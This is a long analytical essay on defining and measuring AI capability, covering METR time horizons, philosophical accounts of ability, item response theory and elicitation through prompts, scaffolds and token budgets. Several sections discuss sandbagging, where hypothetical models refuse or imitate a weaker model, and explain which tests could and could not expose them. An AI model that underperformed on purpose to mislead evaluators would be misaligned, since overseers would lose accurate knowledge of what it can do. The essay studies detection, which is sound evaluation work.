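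Named datasets serve mostly as necessary conditions on this scale. To earn the points for common sense, for example, a system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and above 80% on another about everyday morality. This comes close to the full tester-relative definition, because a system that fails doesn't get the points, whatever the reason. Companies sometimes train a model on questions like those in a test, which can inflate its score, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword the questions or use similar new ones. They propose no check for scores that are too low. One of their sample questions asks for the name of a well-known person in a picture. A model trained never to identify people in photographs would lose the point even if it recognised the face.

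### Time horizons

A different kind of scale measures ability in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates as it tests new models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time that a human expert needs, not the time that the model takes. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h the horizon, the curve has the form

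> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With β = 1 and a horizon of four hours, the model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR describes its procedure in unusual detail, so it is easy to see where the results depend on the tester. Its staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix any failures that seem unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Afterwards they check whether the token limit was too tight, and they correct the scores of runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. So METR, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, looks for some causes of low scores as well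 as high ones. It lists no step for detecting a model that fails on purpose.

The choice of tasks has a large effect. When METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, it attributed the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and only a small part to new testing software. Even the new suite soon became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the suite contained so few tasks that were hard enough. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis inspired by METR's, the same model reached about 38 hours on a different set of tasks. The confidence intervals overlap, so part of the difference may be chance. But METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude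 across all economically valuable work.

By May 2026 METR was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model can have an ability that no choice of prompt or scaffold would reveal, because the tester has no tasks hard enough to show it. METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the update shows some abilities still growing exponentially.

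The November update also included tasks that no program can mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Within a year, though, METR's ratings of newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The bar here is the opinion of METR's own researchers. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what this gap means. They want to know whether the models lack an ability or whether the conditions of real work keep them from using it. Under a tester-relative definition of capability, there would be little to disagree about.

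### If a system does not show its level

Suppose a system could reach some level on each of these scales but doesn't do so in the test. This could be because its testers haven't found the right prompt or scaffold, or because the system consistently holds back on purpose.

| Scale | The testers missed the right method | The system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | At the level in principle; below it in practice until someone demonstrates it | The same |
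| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Low placing, with a warning if testers allow for poor prompts | Low placing, with nothing to suggest that it is wrong |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No points from this grader, though another may award them | No points from any grader it holds back from |
| METR's time horizon | Short horizon, unless work on the practice tasks turns up a better scaffold | Short horizon |

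Only "Levels of AGI" has a concept, "potential", that clearly covers an ability nobody has seen, and it offers no way to establish such an ability except by demonstration. A time horizon is closer to what Block called a disposition. It predicts how often an agent, meaning a model in its scaffold, will succeed under conditions like those of the test. A short horizon is therefore a correct prediction for a system that always holds back. Someone who reads it as a limit on what the model could do with a different scaffold or a reason to try is making an error. Companies that set danger thresholds have to deal with that reading, so some thresholds come with rules about elicitation.

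### What behavioural scales do well

There are still good reasons to measure behaviour. A behavioural scale can compare a person, a chess computer and a language model without first settling how any of them works. Morris and colleagues mention a 1997 definition of AGI that required a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Modern language models succeeded with a design that does not depend on learning as people do, so a scale tied to the brain might have ranked them badly just as they were becoming useful. Systems also affect people through their behaviour. A company that wants to replace a piece of software, or a government worried about cyberattacks, needs to know what a system will get done. Outsiders can usually test a system's behaviour even when its developer keeps the internals secret.

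The principle "capabilities, not processes" keeps mechanisms out of the *definition* of a level, but testers can still examine a system's mechanisms for evidence that it has reached one. Morris and colleagues note that research into the inner workings of models may one day make it possible to measure processes.

Comparisons between models can also be accurate when the individual measurements are not. If testers elicit the same fraction of every model's true horizon, each published figure is too low, but the doubling time is right because the fraction cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time was similarly insensitive to uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in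 either direction, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal doublings of an AI system's time horizon may represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examines results for 26 AI systems using a statistical model of task difficulty. Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

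The fraction of the true horizon that testers bring out may also change over time. Suppose true horizons double every four months, and so grow eightfold in a year. If testers bring out the whole horizon at the start of the year but only half of it at the end, they will measure a fourfold increase and a doubling time of six months. Nobody could distinguish this from slower progress using only the measured horizons.

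## Ability as something behind performance

The phrase "true horizon" implies that a model has a horizon whether or not anyone measures it, and that testers may bring out only part of it. This requires an account of ability that doesn't mention testers, and there are two main candidates. Philosophers often explain an ability by what would happen if its owner tried to use it. Psychologists treat ability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On either account, a system can have an ability that nobody has brought out, but both have difficulty with systems that fail on purpose.

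### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with everyday mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but runs out of working memory. By contrast, a person who speaks only English and can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

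To tell these cases apart, psychologists guess what might be getting in the way, remove it and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax, so it is safer to conclude that he lacked the competence for language.

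Firestone recommends the same care when comparing people with machines. For example, an image classifier may have to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually describe a picture freely. Some differences in their answers may come from that restriction alone.

The method works only for obstacles that someone has thought of, and none of Firestone's subjects conceals what it knows. If a model fails on purpose, and keeps failing after testers reword the questions, lengthen the time limit and add tools, the testers will reach the same conclusion that the researchers reached about Nim, with the same apparent justification.

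### What would happen on trying

The conditional analysis of ability brings in willingness explicitly:

> S has the ability to do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the idea to David Hume and G. E. Moore. Moore wrote "chose" in 1912, but later philosophers preferred "tried", partly because people do many things without first choosing to. Block's capacity formulation let internal states vary without specifying which ones. The analysis narrows that formulation by varying only whether the agent tries. Block's reluctant machine still has the ability, because it would answer well if it tried.

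As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the analysis matches everyday judgements about most actions, so even its critics have to explain why it is nearly right. It still goes wrong in two ways.

A person can have an ability even when an attempt to use it would fail. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) gives the example of someone who can do a handstand but is drunk, or standing on a shaky boat. She would fall over if she tried, yet she has not lost the ability. Philosophers call such an ability *masked*. The word comes from discussions of objects such as a fragile glass stuffed with packaging, which would not break if struck but is still fragile. One reply is to separate general abilities from specific ones. The woman on the boat keeps the general ability to do handstands but lacks the specific ability to do one there and then. Awkwardly, this implies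 that anyone who tries and fails lacked the specific ability, so if a coin slips through your fingers, you were unable to pick it up.

The opposite error arises when the attempt would succeed but the agent cannot make it. This is the Lehrer–Chisholm objection, after Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm. In Kittle's version of Lehrer's example, somebody offers Larry a bowl of red sweets:

1. If Larry tried to take a sweet, he would take one.
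2. Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets and is unable even to try.
3. The only way for him to take a sweet is to try to.
4. Larry is therefore unable to take one.

The first step is all that the conditional analysis asks for, so it wrongly implies that Larry can take a sweet.

Vetter and Jaster discuss a similar case, a woman called Betty who is in a coma and can't raise her arm. The coma may have disabled the mechanism that would raise it, or it may only have prevented her from trying. If the mechanism is intact, the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin thinks that "Betty can raise her arm" is true in some contexts and false in others. Vetter and Jaster reply that, in one important sense, an ability requires being able to start the action oneself. Whether an intact mechanism is enough for an ability is also a question for AI models. A customer cares about what a model will do when asked,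 but someone worried about misuse also has reason to care about an intact mechanism that another person might find a way to start.

Chisholm's repair added the condition that nothing at the time is sufficient to cause the agent not to try. This condition fits language models badly. A model that always picks the highest-scoring continuation is a deterministic function of its input, so whenever it doesn't try, its weights and input are sufficient to cause it not to. Taken literally, the condition would mean that such a model lacks every ability it isn't using at that moment.

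In 2017, Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a repair, on which someone can do X if some action is "practically available" to them and they would do X if they tried to perform that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this doesn't explain what makes an action practically available. Taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Larry, and a theory of ability should explain that difference.

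### Harding and Sharadin's account of models

Kittle points out that people ascribe abilities to things that cannot try, such as a detector that can register a particular particle. Language models may or may not be able to try. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt the conditional analysis to models without deciding whether models are agents.

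Harding and Sharadin first identify a language model with its weights and architecture, which together define a function from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. They treat the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the scaffold and any filters as background conditions. They regard this definition as a convention, and suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all its evaluations. By their convention, fine-tuning produces a different model. DeepMind's cognitive profiles describe whole systems instead, so "the model can do X" may be true under one definition and false under the other.

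They then set three requirements for an account of capability:

- **Reliability.** The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer whatever, but it would be odd to say that it can do mathematics.
- **Competence and performance.** An ability should stay the same when testers change the method of elicitation. Worked examples in the prompt may raise a model's score without giving it a new ability.
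- **Non-coincidence.** Success by accident should not count. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises, largely by relying on three crude rules. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples designed to make the rules give wrong answers.

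They think that most AI researchers work with what they call the orthodox definition:

> M can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which M reliably does X.

This is the tester-relative schema without the tester, since it doesn't matter whether anyone knows the right conditions or has the resources to create them. It therefore covers unelicited abilities. Philosophers have a similar analysis of human ability, on which someone can do a thing if doing it is compatible with their nature and circumstances. Mandelkern (2023) tests this analysis in *Chance, Ability, and Control* with the example of Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. A bullseye is possible on her next throw, so on this analysis she is able to hit one, though most people hesitate to agree. Mandelkern argues that if she tries and succeeds, even by luck, she was able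 to do it on *that* throw. But he expects everyone to accept that one lucky hit doesn't show that she can hit bullseyes in general. Most claims about what AI models can do are about general ability.

The orthodox definition deals with Susie by requiring reliability. Harding and Sharadin argue that it still fails to exclude coincidence. One of their examples is a prompt that reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. A single prompt like this does not make the model reliable at addition. But the definition allows any rule for turning questions into prompts, including one that inserts the right answer each time. Under that rule, a model that can copy a number would "add" perfectly. Greenblatt and colleagues would exclude such prompts as unreasonable. Harding and Sharadin instead add a condition about trying:

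> M can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of M's output.

They say that a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X. Their argument does not depend on whether this is trying in the full human sense.

### A test for trying

An explanation of an output should let testers predict what would happen if the input were slightly different. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a behavioural test. A model is trying to do X if its output changes when testers alter something that matters to X, and stays the same when they alter something that doesn't.

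If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 will give the same answer after the first change, so it fails the test. Harding and Sharadin also consider a model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60. If it happens to reply 57, it will probably give another number when "plus" replaces the plus sign, so it fails too.

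The answer need not be right. A model that says 56, moves to 57 when 23 becomes 24, and isn't affected by the wording is trying to add and failing. This allows testers to separate failed attempts from outputs that were not attempts at all, which they do in a five-step protocol:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and prepare many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
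3. Run every query and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
5. If under some set of conditions the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, it can do X. If there is no such set, it can't.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 sums correctly, gets 10 wrong and replies to the other 30 with a remark about the weather. It would score 60% on an ordinary benchmark. The protocol discards the 30 remarks, which raises the score to 60 out of 70, or about 86%. If the threshold is 80%, the model fails the ordinary benchmark but passes under the protocol.

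Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to explain several familiar effects. Worked examples in a prompt help a model try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes success more likely once it tries. Training on human preferences, which companies use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly affects how often a model tries. A content filter that blocks every harmful answer masks an ability that the model still has in general, though the model and filter together do not have it.

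They admit that their behavioural test has limits. In some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers can't find a harmless change for comparison. Two activities may also produce identical behaviour under all conditions. Testers can never fully establish from behaviour which explanation is best, so they may have to examine a model's internal processing.

### Two models that hold back

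Two hypothetical sandbaggers, not from Harding and Sharadin's paper, show the scope of the account. The refuser knows chemistry but answers every chemistry question with the same sentence, "I don't know." The imitator can add but answers as a weaker model would.

The refuser's output never changes with the question, so step 4 discards all of it and leaves no evidence for step 5. If we say that the model reliably succeeds whenever it tries, because it never tries and fails, we must also say that a program that picks tokens at random knows chemistry. Block's first definition made untested stones intelligent for the same reason. If we say instead that a model with no attempts has no ability, we wrongly conclude that the refuser doesn't know chemistry.

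Harding and Sharadin caution that the more outputs testers discard, the less they should trust the result. They add that if a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, it may be better to define success by its internal states. It is therefore sensible to reach no verdict on the model that refuses.

Their definition does better than their protocol, because it covers all background conditions, while testers can try only several. Suppose the refuser answers chemistry questions correctly once customers use it. Then it tries and succeeds under some conditions, so by their definition it has the ability even if no tester ever reproduces those conditions.

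Harding and Sharadin discuss a harder case, a model whose training against hate speech has worked so well that no input could get it to try to produce any. They are inclined to say that the training removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model *would* produce hate speech if it tried, just as Larry would take a sweet. They suggest borrowing the idea of practically available actions and measuring an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. For this model that probability is close to zero, so it lacks the ability. This answer is right about the model as it stands, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, since outsiders could then alter them. Harding and Sharadin also regard success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, so such a success here would count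 against their answer.

The imitator is more of a problem than the refuser. Asked for 28 + 34, it answers 52, as if it had forgotten to carry the ten. If 28 is changed to 29, it answers 53, and if only the wording changes, it still answers 52. It meets both conditions, so it seems to be trying to add and failing. Turing's machine, whose sum was out by exactly 100, might pass in the same way. After a few hundred such answers, testers following the protocol would conclude that the imitator can't do sums that involve carrying, and they would have no discarded outputs to make them suspect otherwise, as they would with the refuser.

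The test is at fault here, and the definition still holds. Aiming to look like a weak adder explains the imitator's answers better than aiming to add, so they should not count as attempts at addition. To detect this, testers need to change something that would affect imitation but not addition. For example, they might tell the model that nobody will mark its answers, which doesn't change the sum of 28 and 34. If the model then switches to 62, it was doing something other than adding before. But a careful imitator might ignore the remark, and if it imitates the weaker model under every condition that testers can arrange, only its internal processing could reveal the imitation.

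### Ability as a statistical trait

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, replaces trying with a statistical model of how ability produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of capability already relies on such a model, usually without stating it.

In the simplest version, classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error:

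> observed score = true score + error

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, and it assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. If that holds, averaging over many questions brings the observed score close to the true one. Jo and Wilson think nearly all AI benchmarks depend on this theory, because the benchmarks report a simple average.

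Item response theory also takes account of how hard each question, or item, is. In its basic form,

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the probability of success is 50%. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 3. A system with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance on the first item and a 50% chance on the second. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller version, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a number for each item. The larger this number, the more sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the time a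 task takes humans as the difficulty.

Statisticians can't observe ability directly, so they estimate it as the value that makes the system's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. In the basic form of the model, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the number the system got right.

Ability in this sense is meant to belong to the system and to predict its results on items it has never seen. But the estimate of ability depends on the theory. Jo and Wilson note that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different items. They think no theory is best for every purpose, and offer an Evaluation Card on which researchers can document their assumptions.

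### Scales of ability and demand

Standard item response theory usually estimates an item's difficulty from the results of the systems that take the test, so a system's ability estimate depends partly on which other systems took it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating each item's demands from its content. They wrote 18 scales, 11 for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for other sources of difficulty. Each scale runs from 0, for items that don't need the ability at all, to "5 or above".

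A psychological puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle's demand might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the written rules to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers then plotted how often each of 15 language models succeeded as demand rose, and used the curves to estimate each model's ability on every scale.

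In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task requires 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. An average score could not support such a prediction. When they wrote, the model DeepSeek-R1 had scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but nobody could tell from that figure which problems it would miss. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, methods that used the demand ratings made better predictions than methods that didn't. The profiles also suggested that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while reasoning at length improved abilities such as logic and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds.

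The two extra scales help prevent some mistaken estimates. One measures how unusual an item is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other measures the item's volume. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it will pass a question that requires ten correct additions only about 60% of the time, although its ability to add is the same.

This comes closer than the company scales to measuring something behind performance, because it separates what an item requires from what a system has. But the explanation of a failure holds only if the system used the ability it has. If the system in the example really had a 5 in the second ability but held back throughout the test, its profile would still show a 2, and the explanation of its failures would be false.

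### Capabilities and propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that abilities alone do not predict success, because propensities such as aversion to risk matter too. Having more of a capability never hurts performance, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both may fail even if they can work out the averages.

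They represent this by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling one, so that success is most likely inside a band. They tested the method on six families of language models, pushing the models' propensities in each direction. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together gave better predictions than either alone.

Sandbagging is an unusual propensity, since a model can do too much of it but hardly too little.

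### How deliberate failure distorts the estimate

Suppose a model spoils a fraction w of the answers it would have got right. If its true score is T, its expected observed score is (1 − w)T, so the average error is −wT. For a given w, this error is larger in size for a more capable model, which has more right answers to spoil. This violates both assumptions of classical test theory, that errors average zero and that they are uncorrelated with the true score. Jo and Wilson warn that wording, settings and context shift the scores of AI systems in systematic ways. They show how to allow for wording by assuming that its effects cancel out over all the natural ways of phrasing a question, but the effects of a habit of failing would not cancel out.

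Some psychometric models include a "slip", a wrong answer from someone who has the necessary skills, and a "guess", a right answer from someone who doesn't. Even with these included, a tester can't tell from a low score whether an AI model has the skills. If a skilled AI model slips on 95% of the items and an unskilled one guesses 5% of them correctly, both get 5%, and their scores on those items don't distinguish them.

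The pattern of failures may be more informative when items vary in difficulty. An invented test has 100 easy items (difficulty −2), 100 medium ones (0) and 100 hard ones (2). The table shows how many items each model would get right on average and what ability a tester would infer, both calculated with the basic formula. Every model except the weak one has a true ability of 2.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Estimated ability |
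|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, does its best | 98 | 88 | 50 | 236 | 2.0 |
| Weak, does its best | 79 | 33 | 6 | 118 | −0.7 |
| Capable, spoils half its right answers at random | 49 | 44 | 25 | 118 | −0.7 |
| Capable, imitates the weak model | 79 | 33 | 6 | 118 | −0.7 |
| Capable, fails every hard item | 98 | 88 | 0 | 186 | 0.8 |

The three models with a total of 118 all receive the same ability estimate, −0.7, but the one that fails at random has an odd pattern of results. A system with that ability should solve about 79 easy items, and chance would rarely change that number by more than about eight. This model solves only 49. It also solves 25 hard items, when the tester would expect six. Statisticians call such a mismatch between a theory and the data a misfit, and this one is large enough to show that something is wrong.

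The tester can even recover the hidden ability by adding the propensity to the formula:

> P(success) = (1 − w) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An ability of 2 with w = 0.5 reproduces the results of 49, 44 and 25. Most of the evidence of spoiling comes from the easy items. A system that solves 25 of 100 hard items should almost never miss an easy one, so its low success rate on easy items suggests how much it is spoiling. If all the items were equally hard, low ability and frequent spoiling would give the same result, and the tester could not tell them apart.

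The same calculation gives the wrong answer for the imitator. Its results match those of an honest weak model exactly, so the best fit is an ability of −0.7 with no spoiling. The imitator needs a fairly accurate idea of which items a weaker model would miss, because a mistake about that would produce a misfit the tester could find.

The model that fails every hard item falls between these cases. A system with an ability of 0.8 should solve about 69 medium items and 23 hard ones, so solving 88 medium items and no hard ones is a poor fit. But a tester who sees success drop sharply as items get harder may think that the system has reached its limit. A model could also produce this pattern to hide only its most advanced skills.

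A misfit is weaker evidence of sandbagging in AI systems than these figures suggest, because honest systems can produce one too. Zhou and colleagues describe language models that solve very difficult college mathematics but make mistakes in basic arithmetic. A broken grader or a question that combines several tasks could have a similar effect. Sandbagging can also go undetected if a tester estimates difficulty from the results of a group of models. If most of them hold back on the same easy items, those items will look hard and the misfit will shrink or disappear. Ratings based on an item's content, like those of Zhou and colleagues, would still show that the models were failing at something easy.

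## Abilities that appear only with better prompts, tools or more attempts

A model can also score low because its output limit is too short, rather than because it fails deliberately. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a test in which eleven language models received the same prompt twice and had to answer in the data format JSON. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, eight of them ran out of room and returned invalid output. With 8,000 tokens, all eleven returned valid output, though they had learned nothing between the two runs.

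A tester who used only the lower limit would have left the ability to write valid JSON unelicited. Eliciting such an ability takes only a new method, but someone has to discover that method first, and with language models this has sometimes taken years.

### How the methods work

In 2020, OpenAI found that the largest versions of its GPT-3 model could do many tasks without further training if a few solved examples came before the question. This technique is called few-shot prompting. A bare question can be followed by many kinds of text, including more questions, and solved examples make it clearer what should come next.

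Gwern Branwen (2020), a writer who experimented with GPT-3 that summer, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model produce outputs. Nearly every time GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine". A right answer doesn't always prove knowledge, because it can also come from luck or from a hint in the prompt. A hundred failures may be good evidence that a model doesn't know something, but they don't prove it, because the next prompt could still bring out the knowledge.

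In 2022, researchers found that large models did better at arithmetic and logic if the solved examples in the prompt included the reasoning as well as the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem with several steps if it has to answer immediately. Writing down the result of each step lets it use that result in the next one. Recent models do this unprompted in their reasoning modes, and testers can often set the maximum length of the reasoning.

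Scaffolds help with work that involves trial and error or a long memory. For example, a scaffold can run the model's code, show the model the error message and let it try again. A tester can also collect many attempts and pick the best.

### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to compare a method that adds ten points on a mathematics test with one that adds five on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit. Let C be the amount of computation that went into training a model. Let C′ be the amount that would produce a model able to reach the same score *without* the new method. Then

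> compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher with solved examples in its prompt than a version with 175 billion parameters did without them. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Adding the examples therefore helped the smaller version more than using about 26 times as much training compute (175/6.7) would have.

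| Method | Benchmark | Gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples | SuperGLUE | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | School mathematics | About 9 | Up to 10 times higher |
| An agent that tests its code and reflects on failures | Short programming tasks | More than 10 | About 80 times higher |
| 100 solutions, with a trained checker to pick one | Mathematical word problems | More than 26 | About 200 times higher |

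Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single one. Gains also depend on the benchmark and the model. Solved examples were worth only about a twofold increase in training compute on some other tests, and step-by-step reasoning helped more recent models less. The measure doesn't work if the bare model can't do the task, since extra training may never make up for a missing web browser. Still, most of the methods they surveyed, some of which involve light fine-tuning, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. They suggest a "safety buffer", so that precautions start before tests show a dangerous level of ability.

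### Low scores that testers overturned

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It scores an AI system by how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

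OpenAI stands to gain from that result, but the benchmark's organisers later measured a larger difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

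Scaffolding has also raised models' scores in mathematics. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 had published scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports about 85.7% for all three when each worked in a scaffold that repeatedly checked and revised its proofs. The test had only six problems, but luck is unlikely to explain gains of more than 45 points in all three models.

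Not every change of scaffold matters this much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart, or 14 points if runs affected by a software fault count as failures instead of being excluded. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, the gap was only 6 points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

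METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the companies' own coding software would beat METR's simpler scaffolds. When METR resampled its data to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, about what would be expected if the two were equally good. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise reports that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

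The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were probably large because the first scaffold gave the model no access to its earlier thinking. Switching between two good scaffolds may gain little, but a tester can't assume that a scaffold is good for one model because it suited another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the same change of scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others'. They recommend running a system in several scaffolds and taking the best result to find out the most it can do.

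### Scores at different levels of effort

Comparing two settings doesn't show whether a third would score higher, so researchers plot scores against effort, usually the number of tokens a model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. A model could submit up to 999 answers. They told the model whether each answer was right in only half the runs.

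| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Average gain in points | Had the curve flattened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | For the two oldest models, but generally not for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | For most models, well above the usual budget |
| TerminalBench (technical tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | For no model |
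| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | For some models |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | For every model, within the usual budget |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget there rose by only about a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add roughly nine points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

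Larger token budgets substantially improved models' performance on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. On simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI saw no plateau even at 100 million tokens.

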